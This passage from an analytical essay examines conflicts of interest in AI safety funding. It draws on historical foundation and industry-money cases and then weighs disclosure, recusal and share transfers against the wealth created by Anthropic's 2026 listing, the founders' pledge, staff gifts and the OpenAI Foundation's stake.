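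Stuckler and colleagues returned to the subject in PLoS Medicine four years later, tracing the money, board members and grants of five large health funders. They focused most on a Gates grant involving Coca-Cola. The foundation had put $7.5 million into an $11.5 million project to help farmers supply fruit for the company's juices. It owned Coca-Cola shares both directly and through Berkshire Hathaway, the investment company of Warren Buffett, who was a Gates trustee and had sat on Coca-Cola's board until 2006. Less than 3% of the foundation's global health money went to chronic diseases such as diabetes, which researchers associate with sugary drinks.

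The financial incentive was tiny, however. Based on the study's figures, the foundation's two holdings came to about 0.7% of Coca-Cola. The project would have had to add more than $1 billion to the company's value before the foundation's shares gained as much as the grant cost. Buffett's long association with the company and the foundation's admiration for its distribution network seem more likely than the shares to have influenced the grant. Stuckler and colleagues acknowledged that they could map the ties but not tell whether any had led to a particular decision.

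They doubted that disclosure and recusal were enough. All their information was already public, but assembling it took considerable time and effort. They recommended selling conflicting shares or putting them in a blind trust, whose owner doesn't know what it holds. They also wanted independent audits and a say for the people the grants were meant to help.

Heirs to the Standard Oil fortune run the Rockefeller Brothers Fund, which spends about $15 million a year on climate change. On 22 September 2014, the fund announced that it would sell its fossil fuel investments, and it eventually reduced them to less than 1% of its portfolio, according to Philea's *Investing in our mission*. Over the five years to the end of 2019, it earned an average of 7.76% a year after costs, compared with 6.71% for a simple portfolio of 70% shares and 30% bonds that included fossil fuels, according to Climate Action's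 *Rockefeller fund reveals case study of success after divestment*.

The fund has an interest in showing that divestment pays, and its returns depended on what its managers bought as well as what they avoided. The timing was also lucky, because oil prices collapsed within months of the announcement. A consultant's review in 2025 again found that the fund had beaten its main benchmark. ImpactAlpha's *Without oil, Rockefeller Brothers Fund demonstrates mission-aligned outperformance* gives the return for 2014 to 2024 as 7.76% a year, the same figure as for the earlier five years, so someone may have reused the old number. The results show that a foundation with about a billion dollars could give up a whole industry without obvious damage to its income, but they are not evidence that the sale affected oil companies.

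### Industry money: tobacco and natural gas

On 13 September 2017 the tobacco company Philip Morris International announced its support for the new Foundation for a Smoke-Free World. The company expected to pay about $80 million a year for 12 years, or $960 million in all. Fifteen days later the World Health Organization refused to work with the foundation and advised governments to do the same.

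WHO (2017) based its refusal on the company's conduct. Philip Morris was still fighting taxes, graphic warnings and advertising bans, which were known to reduce smoking. It had recently spent about $24 million on an unsuccessful case against Uruguay over warnings on cigarette packets. The tobacco industry had also promoted "light" cigarettes for years while knowing they were no safer. The WHO agreed there were unanswered questions about alternatives to cigarettes, but did not think companies that might sell those alternatives should pay for the research.

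The foundation's president had worked at the WHO while countries negotiated its tobacco treaty. The Wire reported that he insisted his work was independent. The treaty's secretariat replied that he did not represent its views, and that Philip Morris would reportedly be the foundation's only funder. In 2024 the foundation changed its name to Global Action to End Smoking, and the WHO repeated its refusal.

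The WHO made its decision before the foundation had produced any research, so the episode can't show whether the money would have biased the results. A blanket refusal risks rejecting good research, but it is easy to apply because nobody has to check each study for subtle distortions. In this case it also denied Philip Morris the WHO's approval, which may have been worth more to the company than the research.

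Between 2007 and 2010, the Sierra Club, America's largest environmental campaign group, secretly took about $26 million from the natural gas industry, mostly from Aubrey McClendon, the chief executive of Chesapeake Energy. The money helped pay for Beyond Coal, a campaign to close coal power stations and stop new ones. Time magazine revealed the gifts in February 2012, in a report excerpted by SEJ (2012). Michael Brune, the club's executive director, said he had stopped the gifts after taking over. The club turned down another $30 million.

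Both sides gained, because the club wanted to move the country away from coal and Chesapeake wanted power stations to burn gas. McClendon later told shareholders that he had no regrets, because gas and coal were competing for market share. The Washington Free Beacon's *Clean Energy Gets Dirty* quotes a coal industry spokesman who compared the club to a hit man.

The money probably didn't change the club's view of coal, but it may have affected its view of gas. Members in New York wanted the club to oppose fracking, a way of extracting gas that they blamed for serious damage in other states. Their account, in Sierra Club's *Fracking* (2012), says most national board members knew little about the subject. The few who did thought good regulation could deal with the problems and that the country needed gas as a "bridge fuel" from coal to renewable energy. The New York members suspected something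 was wrong, and the revelation about the money seemed to explain it.

By 2012, two years after it stopped taking the money, the club was running a campaign called Beyond Natural Gas. The timing is consistent with the gifts having held the club back, but also with the club responding to the evidence, because concern about fracking was growing in the same years. The secrecy made the more suspicious explanation easier to believe. Just before Time's report, the club assured members that it took no money from the company, according to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Sierra Club Tells Members We Don’t Take Money from Chesapeake Energy* (2012). This may have been literally true by then, but it was badly misleading.

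The Sierra Club case resembles OpenAI's complaint that investors in its competitors were funding its critics. The important difference is that Tallinn's fund published its grant to Encode, so Encode's supporters, unlike the Sierra Club's members, could judge the funding for themselves.

### What went with independence, and what differs in AI

The Ford Foundation's trustees were trying to diversify by the 1950s, while Johnson & Johnson's influence at the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation lasted for decades. One likely reason is the difference in leadership. Paul Hoffman, the Ford Foundation's president from 1950 to 1953, had been an executive at a rival carmaker, Studebaker, and had helped carry out the Marshall Plan. The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation began its national work under company executives. Outside trustees have less reason to protect a company and more reason to notice the risk of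 depending on it.

A deadline also helps. Johnson wanted his foundation to keep its shares forever, and the foundation says it reduced its holding because of the 1969 Act. Without a deadline, the people who decide when to sell can always find a reason to wait, especially if the shares are rising.

Having several sources of income made it easier to turn down a funder. The Sierra Club could refuse $30 million and keep operating, but a foundation with a single corporate funder would have had to close or find a replacement, however honest its staff were. These patterns come from a handful of famous cases, most of which became famous because something looked wrong, so foundations that managed their ties quietly and well would be missing.

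AI companies also grow much faster than Ford or Johnson & Johnson did when their foundations were selling, so selling gradually is less effective. A foundation that sold a fifth of its AI shares in a year when the price tripled would become more dependent on the company, because its remaining shares would be worth 2.4 times its original holding. The Ford Foundation took 18 years to sell, and many safety funders think the most important decisions about AI will come sooner than that.

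The incentives can be far larger too. Tallinn's fund recommended $516,000 for Encode. At Anthropic's May 2026 valuation, a grant of that size would pay for itself, on paper, if it raised the company's value by about $45 million, or 0.005%. The Gates Foundation's grant would have had to raise Coca-Cola's value by nearly 1%. This is no evidence about Tallinn's motives, but a financial return that was implausible for Gates is easy to imagine for an early investor in Anthropic. (The OpenAI Foundation, whose wealth is a large stake in OpenAI, is closer to the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation in the early 1970s.)

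Safety funders who sell their AI shares might also lose influence inside the companies. The Rockefeller Brothers Fund did not need its oil shares to do its climate work, but Tallinn bought his AI shares partly to have a voice inside the companies, although he now thinks he has little influence at Anthropic.

The tobacco precedent is the hardest to apply to AI safety. The WHO could refuse all contact with the industry because researchers already knew which policies reduced smoking and could study cigarettes without the manufacturers' help. AI safety researchers have no comparable set of proven measures, and they can't test an unreleased model unless the company that built it provides access.

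## Do disclosure, recusal and giving away the shares remove the conflict?

The World Health Organization could protect itself from tobacco money by refusing it, but safety funders wanted to stay close to the AI companies, so they have mostly tried to manage the resulting conflicts of interest. They have disclosed some ties and moved some people out of conflicted roles, and Moskovitz and Tuna have given away shares now worth billions of dollars.

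### Disclosure

On its page for the 2017 OpenAI grant, Open Philanthropy named the friends and relatives its staff had at OpenAI. Five months later, in August 2017, it generally stopped publishing relationship disclosures with its grants. It also removed most of the old ones from its website.

In its Relationship Disclosure Policy, Open Philanthropy said it had changed its mind about what information was important to share, and that some disclosures "seemed to unnecessarily infringe on the privacy of our staff and grantees". It kept a few disclosures where people had already discussed the tie in public or where readers needed it to understand the basic case for a grant. It might still publish new ones when it thought they would help others learn from its work or give more effectively. There is no public sign that Coefficient Giving has gone back to the old practice.

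Open Philanthropy could have disclosed its staff's personal ties to grantees and protected people's privacy by leaving out names. The privacy concern is reasonable, because a public notice that a grantmaker is dating a grantee's employee exposes two people's private lives, and the employee may never have asked for a grant. But a sentence such as "a person who worked on this grant has a close relative at the grantee" would tell readers most of what they need to know.

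The change also made it harder to interpret a page without a disclosure. Before August 2017, when Open Philanthropy disclosed relationships routinely, a missing disclosure suggested that there was no important tie. Since then, it could also mean that Open Philanthropy knew of a tie and decided not to publish it. Open Philanthropy now judges which of its own conflicts are worth mentioning, and those conflicts could bias its judgement.

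Outsiders quickly noticed the new policy. Vipul Naik's public record of his dealings with Open Philanthropy lists a Facebook post he wrote about it on 30 August 2017. Years later, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum called Open Philanthropy fairly transparent about Karnofsky's ties, citing the OpenAI page. Another replied that the organisation might not mention similar conflicts today, and that the OpenAI disclosure might have stayed up only because people had already discussed it.

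The same critic pointed out that Dario and Daniela Amodei both became vice presidents at OpenAI after the grant, and did not know of any public report of this by Open Philanthropy. Disclosures can go out of date, and this one did while Karnofsky was still on OpenAI's board. He married his fiancée, Daniela, and her new role and her brother Dario's made them both senior managers of the company he was helping to oversee.

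Even complete and current disclosure might not help much. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, asked volunteers to estimate the value of the coins in a series of jars. The estimators saw each jar briefly and from a distance. Each received advice from another volunteer who had a better look, and each earned more for an accurate guess. Some advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate. Others earned more when the estimator guessed high, which gave them a conflict of interest, and the experimenters told only some of the estimators about it. The average results, to the nearest dollar, were:

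| What the adviser was paid for | Adviser's suggestion | Estimator's guess |
|---|---|---|
| An accurate guess | $16 | $14 |
| A high guess, undisclosed | $20 | $17 |
| A high guess, disclosed | $24 | $18 |

Disclosure made the estimators more suspicious, and they guessed about $6 below the advice instead of $3. But the advisers had raised their suggestions by $4, so the guesses were still higher, as the advisers wanted. The researchers suggested that advisers may have felt freer to exaggerate once the estimator had been warned, and that they may have exaggerated more because they expected the estimator to discount their advice.

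Unlike a student in an experiment who will never see her partner again, a grantmaker has a reputation to protect, and other people can examine her reasons. Disclosure can also discourage people from acquiring a conflict. *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) found that advisers who could choose whether to have a conflict tended to avoid it if they would have to disclose it. This is a good argument for telling future grantmakers that their shares will be public, but it is less useful for a marriage or an investment that already exists.

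When Karnofsky discussed his wife's shares in 2024, he left people to decide how much to discount his arguments. The estimators in the experiment had an easier version of this problem, with a single number to correct and money at stake, and they still didn't correct it enough. Someone reading an argument for an AI policy has no obvious way to decide whether to discount it by a tenth or a half.

### Recusal

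Recusal means readers don't have to guess how much a conflict affected a decision, but only if they know who made the decision. The public record of who made Open Philanthropy's AI grant decisions is incomplete.

Karnofsky was already married to Anthropic's president when he took over the larger technical safety grants for an interim period in 2021 and 2022. Muehlhauser sat on Anthropic's board for part of the time he led the policy grants.

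Either man may have stepped back from particular grants. Many of Open Philanthropy's older grant pages name a "grant investigator", the employee who did the groundwork, but not who gave final approval or who withdrew. Karnofsky has disclosed his financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through his wife, but that disclosure doesn't show which decisions he left to others. The closest thing to a recusal that outsiders can confirm is that Muehlhauser left Anthropic's board, though he kept his grantmaking role.

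Finding someone to decide in Karnofsky's place would also have been hard. He and Tuna approved the grants in 2018. If they still did in 2021, his withdrawal from a decision affecting Anthropic would have left it to Tuna, who was married to one of Anthropic's investors. Someone more junior could have decided instead, but Karnofsky would still have been that person's boss. An employee who knew whom he was married to could have guessed which decision he would prefer, even if he took no part in it.

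Recusal usually covers decisions about the organisation a person is tied to. That would do little here, because the grants that affect Anthropic mostly go to other groups. A rule limited to grants to Anthropic might never have applied, while a rule covering every grant that affects Anthropic would have kept Karnofsky away from much of the AI programme.

Some decisions are also too general for recusal. The head of a foundation decides how much to spend on AI, how to divide the money between research and politics, and whom to hire. Each of these choices can affect an AI company more than any single grant does. Karnofsky could have avoided them only by giving up the job, as he eventually did.

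### The transfer of Moskovitz and Tuna's shares

Moskovitz and Tuna went further than disclosure or recusal by moving their Anthropic shares into a nonprofit in early 2025. Tuna told Forbes India that they did this so that any gains would go to philanthropy and nobody would suspect a conflict.

Moskovitz and Tuna gave up a lot, because most of the gain in their Anthropic stake came after they had lost any claim to it. Forbes estimated the stake at $500 million in November 2025. If that estimate was based on the $183 billion valuation investors had agreed that autumn, the stake was about 0.27% of the company. At that percentage, it was worth roughly $160 million around the time of the transfer in February 2025, when Fortune put Anthropic's value at $60 billion, and would have been worth about $4 billion when the company listed at $1.5 trillion. The sale of new shares in the meantime will have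 reduced the later figure, but the New York Times article that Matrice Jacobine excerpted also put the stake's value in the billions.

The transfer ended the couple's personal profit, but the charitable budget may still depend on Anthropic. Suppose that a donor has 10 million shares worth $83 each, or $830 million in all. The funder he supports is considering a $2 million grant to an evaluator, whose findings would probably force Anthropic to delay a model and cut the share price by 5%. The cost of that fall depends on who owns the shares:

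| Owner of the shares | Change in the donor's own wealth | Change in the funder's future budget |
|---|---|---|
| The donor | −$41.5 million | None directly |
| A nonprofit that pays for the funder's grants | None | −$41.5 million |
| The same nonprofit, after selling the shares and buying government bonds | None | None |
| A charity with no connection to the funder | None | None directly |

In the second row, the donor has no personal reason to oppose the grant. But the grant costs the funder $2 million in cash and leaves $41.5 million less for its other work. A grantmaker who sincerely wants to save as many lives as possible might notice this and feel virtuous for doing so.

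The share price has already moved by more than that. Bourgi reports in *Elon Musk didn’t sell a single share in SpaceX’s record $85.7B IPO* that Anthropic's stock rose 17% on its first day of trading and then fell nearly 16% over the next three sessions. A nonprofit with 10 million shares would have gained $141 million and then lost about $155 million in less than a week. That loss is more than four times the value of the grants the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in all of 2025.

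The gift may also have changed the couple's wealth more than their motives. Forbes India reported that they had long wanted to give away the vast majority of their fortune as quickly as they could. If they always intended to donate the proceeds from Anthropic, a higher share price appealed to them mainly because it meant a bigger charitable budget, both before and after the transfer. The transfer turned that intention into a commitment, which is valuable because people who gain billions sometimes change their minds about giving them away.

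Defenders can reasonably answer that a charitable budget is a much better motive than a private fortune. The money is meant to serve the same purpose as the grants, and a donor who thinks Anthropic's next model might kill people won't want to protect it just to have more money for grants. But the National Academies' committee also treated an institution's finances as a possible source of conflict. A university's profits don't go to anyone's personal use, but it can still be tempted to go easy on a company whose shares it owns.

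Outsiders can't tell how strong this temptation is for Coefficient, because the couple's spokesman, Mike Levine, declined to name the nonprofit. In September 2026 Moskovitz said "the foundation" held the shares, and Berger said they had not gone to Coefficient. If the owner is Good Ventures, which funds most of Coefficient's grants, the second row of the table applies. If the owner supports only malaria programmes, the last row is closer. With the name, people could also find out who runs the nonprofit, whether it still has the shares and whether it pays for work on AI.

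The overlap in people also weakens Berger's answer, even if the money is separate. Tuna chairs Coefficient, and she and her husband influence the nonprofit that holds the Anthropic shares. According to Forbes India, Tuna and Berger meet weekly to discuss strategy, outreach and how quickly to distribute money over the next couple of years. A large gain on the shares would be relevant to how quickly they distribute money.

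### What Anthropic had to reveal

Anthropic had to publish far more about its insiders in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) than the charities have published about theirs. US law requires a company to file this document before it sells shares to the public, and Anthropic filed it on 26 October.

Financial Express reported from the prospectus that Daniela Amodei received $16.41 million in 2025, including $1.29 million for security and transport and $1.15 million from a share buyback. Her brother's package included $625 for a valuation report. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, an amended prospectus put her holding at 241,408,940 ordinary shares, including some stock options, at the end of September. At the listing price of $83, they were worth about $20 billion. Bourgi reported that further filings confirmed she completed her sale of shares in the offering on 20 November.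 Each founder was due to sell $280.4 million worth, or about 1.4% of their holding.

These figures also measure Karnofsky's conflict of interest better than anything a charity has published. Readers learned in 2017 that he was engaged to Daniela Amodei, and in 2026 they could work out that his household had a $20 billion interest in Anthropic, of which about $4 billion would remain if the founders kept their pledge to give away 80%.

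Securities rules also cover family ties. A company preparing to list must disclose dealings above $120,000 with a director, a senior executive, an owner of more than 5% of its shares, or a close relative of any of them. Karnofsky is married to a director of the company he works for, so the rule covers his pay if it exceeds $120,000, as it almost certainly does. No similar rule required Open Philanthropy to disclose his wife's job to the public when he made grants.

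But the rules do little to reveal the safety funders' own stakes. Tallinn had 1.15% of Anthropic in May 2026, and Moskovitz and Tuna's former stake was probably smaller, so both were well below the 5% threshold. Neither Tallinn nor Moskovitz was a director or an executive. Anthropic didn't have to list such small shareholders in the prospectus unless they sold shares in the offering. A 5% threshold is a poor guide for readers of AI policy research, because someone with 0.3% of Anthropic can also be funding half the field. It makes sense for investors, since a shareholder that small is unlikely to control the company.

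Charities have different obligations, which depend on their legal form:

| Type of organisation | What the US public can usually see |
|---|---|
| Private foundation | Its donors, its grants and a list of its shareholdings, once a year and often many months late |
| Public charity | Its grants and some dealings with insiders, but seldom its donors or which companies' shares it owns |
| Donor-advised fund | Totals for the charity that runs the accounts, but not what is in each account |
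| Charitable LLC | Almost nothing |

If Good Ventures owns the Anthropic shares, they should appear in one of its annual tax returns. If they are in a donor-advised fund, they may never appear anywhere under Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's names. Charities' annual tax returns don't require them to publish who withdrew from a grant decision.

Companies are more open than funders about who holds some important responsibilities. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* names the two members of the board's safety and risk committee, Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan and former White House official Chris Liddell. Nobody outside Open Philanthropy can say with the same confidence who approved a particular AI grant in 2022.

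Securities law also leaves large gaps in disclosure. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, examined the 33 exhibits attached to the filing and found large parts of the commercial contracts blacked out. The rules let a company omit terms that it treats as private and that are not material to investors. Anthropic withheld the revenue targets on which some of Google's funding depends, though a safety researcher might want to know how much pressure those targets put on the company to grow.

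### Giving away shares without giving up votes

In 2024, Karnofsky hesitated over the shares of his wife, Daniela Amodei, partly because they carried important voting rights. The listing has weakened that reason. The founders' majority of the general vote now comes from their separate Class F share, so she could probably give away her ordinary shares and keep most of her power.

Other parts of the structure also let people separate a share's financial value from its vote. Rijo reported that two charities with Anthropic shares have given Dario Amodei irrevocable proxies, so he votes their shares and they cannot take the votes back. Such a charity gains when the share price rises but has no independent say in what the company does.

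Giving away shares can even strengthen an employee's tie to the company. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* reports that employees will get special voting shares almost entirely in proportion to the ordinary shares they have pledged to charity. According to Rijo, employees who go to work for a rival lose these voting shares. An employee who pledges her ordinary shares therefore gives up money but gains a say in the company and a reason to stay. This may be good for Anthropic's governance, since it gives more votes to employees with less to gain from a high share price. But a safety funder that hired or consulted such an employee would still have a conflict to manage.

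### Stronger measures and their costs

A nonprofit could break the link between its budget and Anthropic's share price by selling its shares on a schedule fixed in advance, such as a tenth every quarter regardless of price. Nobody could then delay a sale in the hope that a new model will raise the price, or rush one before a damaging report comes out.

Selling the shares early could cost a nonprofit an enormous amount. If the nonprofit holding Moskovitz and Tuna's shares had sold them at Anthropic's $60 billion valuation of early 2025, it would have received about $160 million for a stake later worth billions. The difference could have paid for a great deal of safety research or many malaria nets. The nonprofit would also have had to find a buyer while Anthropic was private. Public trading makes selling easier, but not immediately. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable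 windfall* reported that many employees could not sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027.

In the meantime, a nonprofit might be able to hedge by having a bank bear some of the losses if the share price falls, usually in return for some of the gains if it rises. Anthropic bans its executives from doing this, according to Financial Express. Companies generally ban it so that managers' wealth depends on the share price, but a safety funder has good reason not to want its own wealth to depend on it. Hedging costs money, though, and the restrictions on early shareholders may forbid it.

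Independent trustees would be a slower but more flexible solution. They could decide when to sell the shares and where the money goes, without instructions from Moskovitz, Tuna or anyone at Coefficient. They would need to publish their names and have no shares, close relatives or recent jobs in AI companies. An ordinary blind trust would not be enough, because everyone would know it held Anthropic shares until the trustees sold them.

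Trustees who understand AI and have no ties to the companies or their funders are hard to find. Outsiders from banking or law would be easier to find, but they might spend the proceeds less well. A donor who cares a great deal about how his money is used may not want to hand it to strangers, and his judgment may be better than theirs.

Under a simpler rule from October 2026, Coefficient by default sends shares from new AI investments to the Against Malaria Foundation. This removes the direct link between an AI company's success and the budget for AI grants. Some of the link could remain if Good Ventures responded by giving less to malaria charities and more to AI safety. Coefficient could prevent this by setting its malaria budget without regard to the value of the shares.

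A public log of recusals would be far cheaper than any of these. For each affected grant, it could record the type of tie, the stage at which the person withdrew and who made the decision instead. Readers would not have to work out how much to discount a conflicted person's judgement, as they do with disclosure alone. If the log had no entries for several years, they would have reason to ask why.

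Open Philanthropy's privacy concerns would also apply to such a log. In a small field, a description such as "a former partner at a small evaluator in Berkeley" might identify someone as surely as a name. Rejected applicants might not want anyone to know they had applied. Coefficient could give the full log to an outside auditor, who would publish the number of recusals, the kinds of tie involved and how often a decision went ahead despite a conflict because no senior person was free of one. The auditor would also have to interview staff, because the log would not show whether someone who left a meeting had discussed the decision with colleagues informally.

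## Safety money that comes from AI company shares

Coefficient can send the shares from its own future investments to malaria charities, but it doesn't control the far larger holdings of people who work at AI companies. Anthropic's listing on 19 November 2026 made many of those people potential donors. The company sold its shares at $83, which valued it at roughly $1.5 trillion, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Officially Prices Its IPO At $83 A Share In $81.3B Debut*. Its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity. The Associated Press, in a report on KSL, valued the promised shares at $112 billion at the listing price.

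In March, when investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion, Transformer estimated that the founders' pledge would come to $37.8 billion. By November the pledge was worth about three times as much, or nearly 14 times the roughly $8 billion that Coefficient has directed to all its causes since 2014.

Much of the new money will probably go to global poverty, health or animal welfare. But AI safety is a small field. Its main funders gave about $566 million in 2025 and expected to give about $1.85 billion in 2026, by Manifund's count. If 1% of the founders' pledge went to safety each year, the field would receive $1.12 billion a year, or about three fifths of the 2026 total. Safety groups could soon depend on gifts from the founders and staff of the companies they study.

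### The founders' pledge

Each founder decides where his or her own money goes. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that the founders had pledged 80% of their "wealth", while in November the Associated Press referred to their equity. The difference is small as long as nearly all of a founder's wealth is Anthropic stock. It could matter if a founder later sold shares and made a lot of money from something else, because a pledge of equity might not cover the new money.

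No contract or deadline for the pledge is public. American courts sometimes enforce a promise to a particular charity that has relied on it, but no charity can sue over a general promise to give money away. A founder who changed his mind would mostly risk his reputation. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy at the Urban Institute, told the Associated Press that few tech executives have "actually managed to empty the safe", though he expects AI donors to feel more urgency than earlier ones.

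The founders also cannot sell most of their stock for 365 days after the listing, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow*, so most of the money is unlikely to reach charities before November 2027. But they sold 23.65 million shares in the offering for about $1.96 billion. If they give 80% of that money to charity too, it will come to roughly $1.6 billion.

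Selling the rest will take time. The holdings that Financial Express took from the amended prospectus total 1.70 billion shares, and 80% of that is 1.36 billion. The true number is somewhat lower because the holdings include some stock options and some shares that Dario Amodei votes on behalf of others. By comparison, Anthropic and its founders sold only 980 million shares in the offering. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*, the prospectus warns that large sales by insiders, or even the expectation of them, could lower the share price. The pledge may therefore raise less than its value on paper.

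### Staff gifts and the votes that come with them

Roughly half of Anthropic's 5,300 or so employees take part in its donation-matching programme, in which the company adds shares of its own when an employee gives shares away. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reported that the company added three shares for each one given by an early hire. If an early hire gave 10,000 shares, charity would have received 40,000, worth $3.3 million at the listing price. Other shareholders bear the cost of the match, because each added share slightly reduces their portion of the company.

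Employees choose the charity and often give through a donor-advised fund. A gift to such a fund is final, so it binds the employee much more firmly than the founders' pledge binds the founders. But US law sets no deadline for passing the money on to a working charity. Adam Nash, chief executive of Daffy, which runs these funds and works with Anthropic, expects AI employees to give faster than earlier generations did. He probably knows his customers well, but he also has an interest in making that prediction.

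The staff gifts could be about as large as the founders'. Anthropic estimates that roughly 20% of its shares will serve the public good, counting the founders, the staff and its new fund, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Commits 5% Of Its Shares For Public Benefit*. The fund accounts for 5%. The German market report *Anthropic Aktie* puts the number of shares after the listing at 13.2 billion. The founders' 1.36 billion shares are about 10% of that total, or 7.5% if it includes shares Anthropic has yet to issue. This leaves 5% to 7.5% for staff gifts and matches, or very roughly $50 billion to $110 billion. The estimate depends on the rounded 20% figure and on gifts that many employees have not made yet.

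Staff can sell sooner than the founders. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* reported that staff could sell 10% of their shares on the day of the listing and can sell another 35% after the first quarterly results. The largest block, about 3 billion shares belonging to staff and other early holders, can be sold after the results for the first quarter of 2027, and no later than 17 May.

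After the early sales, most employees must use a trading plan that fixes the number of shares, the price and the date in advance. Many will have to wait 60 days between making a plan and selling. Anthropic wants to prevent insider trading, but the rule also helps philanthropy, because an employee who hears that an evaluator is about to publish a damaging report can't rush to sell before it comes out.

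Anthropic employees who pledge to donate shares can also gain votes. Anthropic will issue special voting shares, called Class E, only to employees other than the founders, roughly in proportion to their pledges. These shares carry no claim on profits. If two colleagues each own 100,000 shares, and one pledges 80,000 while the other pledges 10,000, the first would get about eight times as many special votes.

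The link between votes and pledges comes from Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus. Financial Express, which used the amended version, confirms that the votes are limited and go to staff, but doesn't mention pledges. Both say the shares have no economic value. Mowshowitz adds that they expire when the founders lose their controlling share.

The Anthropic staff with the most special votes will also have the most to donate. A charity that offends them could lose donors who have a say in the company's governance.

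### Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

A month before the listing, Anthropic announced that it would commit 5% of its shares to a new fund if stockholders approved. According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the board may contribute another 2% for every 50% the company's value rises above a baseline. At the listing price, 5% of the company was worth between $55 billion and $75 billion, depending on whether shares not yet issued are counted.

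Anthropic had not disclosed the baseline or any ceiling on the fund's stake when Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund* looked into the plan. Suppose that the baseline is $1.5 trillion, that each step is measured from the last, and that the board always agrees to contribute:

| Value of Anthropic | Fund's stake | Value of the stake |
|---|---|---|
| $1.5 trillion | 5% | $75 billion |
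| $2.25 trillion | 7% | $158 billion |
| $3.375 trillion | 9% | $304 billion |

In this example, the company's value rises 2.25 times and the fund's rises fourfold. Anthropic compared the design to executive share awards. Companies use those awards to make executives care about the share price, and charities hoping for money from the fund may come to care about it too.

The promise is fairly weak so far. The additional shares are at the board's discretion, and the Associated Press still described the first 5% as a plan after the listing. Anthropic will own the fund outright as an LLC, a structure it chose so that it could switch between different kinds of giving. A charity must by law use its assets for charitable purposes, whereas a company that owns an LLC can usually change what the LLC does. Anthropic has promised to publish details of the fund's governance in the coming months but has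 given no timetable for distributing the money.

David Sacks wrote on X, "You've put 20% of your equity in an LLC," and said it "remains to be seen" whether this would serve the public good, Asianet Newsable reported. The 20% figure is wrong, since only the fund's 5% would go into the LLC. But his doubt is reasonable while the company making the promise also controls the money. Elon Musk recommended giving the shares directly to the public and said he would do this himself, but didn't explain how.

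Vijar Kohli, a software investor, objected that the fund would dilute other shareholders' votes and give influence to whoever ran it. According to Mowshowitz's account of the prospectus, the fund will hold Class N shares, which have no vote until somebody else buys them. That largely resolves the concern about votes, but the fund's managers would still have considerable influence because they would have tens of billions of dollars to distribute.

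Safety nonprofits may not get much of this money. The uses Anthropic gives as examples are large donations to traditional nonprofits and direct payments to particular groups of people, and it discusses workers who lose out because of AI. Its own safety research will stay inside the company. Anthropic says the fund's shares won't pay for lobbying or political giving anywhere, which should reassure people who suspect regulatory capture. It is less clear whether a research group that does some lobbying could get a grant.

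### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation, a charity, has held 26% of OpenAI since the company restructured in October 2025, and it can appoint the company's board. Olson values the stake at about $130 billion. This figure is probably too low by now, because it implies that OpenAI is worth $500 billion, which was investors' valuation around the time of the restructuring.

At the restructuring, OpenAI announced that the foundation would spend $25 billion on health and on AI resilience, meaning work to help society withstand the risks of AI. The foundation's directors decide how to divide the money and how fast to spend it. As a nonprofit, the foundation must use its wealth for its charitable purpose, so its stake in OpenAI is committed to charity more securely than the Anthropic founders' shares are, but no comparable requirement commits it to AI safety. Manifund estimates the foundation's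 2026 safety grants at $250 million, or 1% of the $25 billion.

The foundation cannot yet sell its shares on a public market, because OpenAI does not plan to list until 2027, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO*. Until then, the foundation will need private buyers or cash donations.

The OpenAI Foundation's conflict of interest is more concentrated than that of Anthropic's employee donors. Thousands of Anthropic employees will decide separately where to give, and some will like a report that others resent. A researcher funded by the OpenAI Foundation has a single donor, which chooses OpenAI's directors and whose wealth depends on the company.

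### What a fall in the share price would do

The Anthropic founders' pledge covers about 1.36 billion shares, so each $1 change in the share price changes the pledge's value by about $1.36 billion. That is more than the $1 billion Coefficient expected to spend on AI safety in all of 2026.

Anthropic's share price has already moved a lot. The table uses figures for the first two weeks of trading from CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*, and also includes a 30% fall from the listing price.

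| Share price | When | Value of the pledge |
|---|---|---|
| $58.10 | A fall of 30% from the listing price | $79 billion |
| $73.85 | Low on 25 November | $101 billion |
| $83.00 | Listing price | $113 billion |
| $122.18 | Record on 3 December | $166 billion |

(The Associated Press's $112 billion is slightly lower than the table's figure for the listing price, probably because the founders sold some shares in the offering.)

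A 30% fall would reduce the value of the pledge by about $34 billion. That is 18 times what all the funders on Manifund's list expected to give to AI safety in 2026, and about 60 times what they gave in 2025. A fall of that size would be ordinary for a stock like this, which fell 36% between its first-day high and its low six days later. It would bring the share price to $58.10, almost as much as the equivalent of $58.90 that investors paid in the private funding round of early summer 2026.

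These comparisons set a lump sum against yearly spending, and most of the lump sum won't go to safety. More realistically, the founders might spread their giving over 20 years and give a tenth of it to AI safety. At the listing price, safety groups would then get $560 million a year, almost exactly what all the funders on the list gave together in 2025. A lasting 30% fall in the share price would cut this by $168 million a year, which is more than any funder except Coefficient gave in 2025.

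A charity with many donors is still exposed to a fall in AI share prices. The founders, the staff and the Public Benefit Fund all hold shares in the same company, and the OpenAI Foundation's stake would probably lose value too if investors lost faith in AI. Stan argued in September that independent scrutiny of frontier AI was coming to depend on the valuations of the companies being scrutinized.

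As Tallinn's investment showed, AI shares can pay off just when safety work seems most needed. But if one of Anthropic's models caused great harm, the company's shares might collapse just as governments wanted more of the evaluations and safety research that those shares were meant to fund. A safety group that had hired people because it expected donations the next year would then have to lay them off.

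### What grantees and advisers expect

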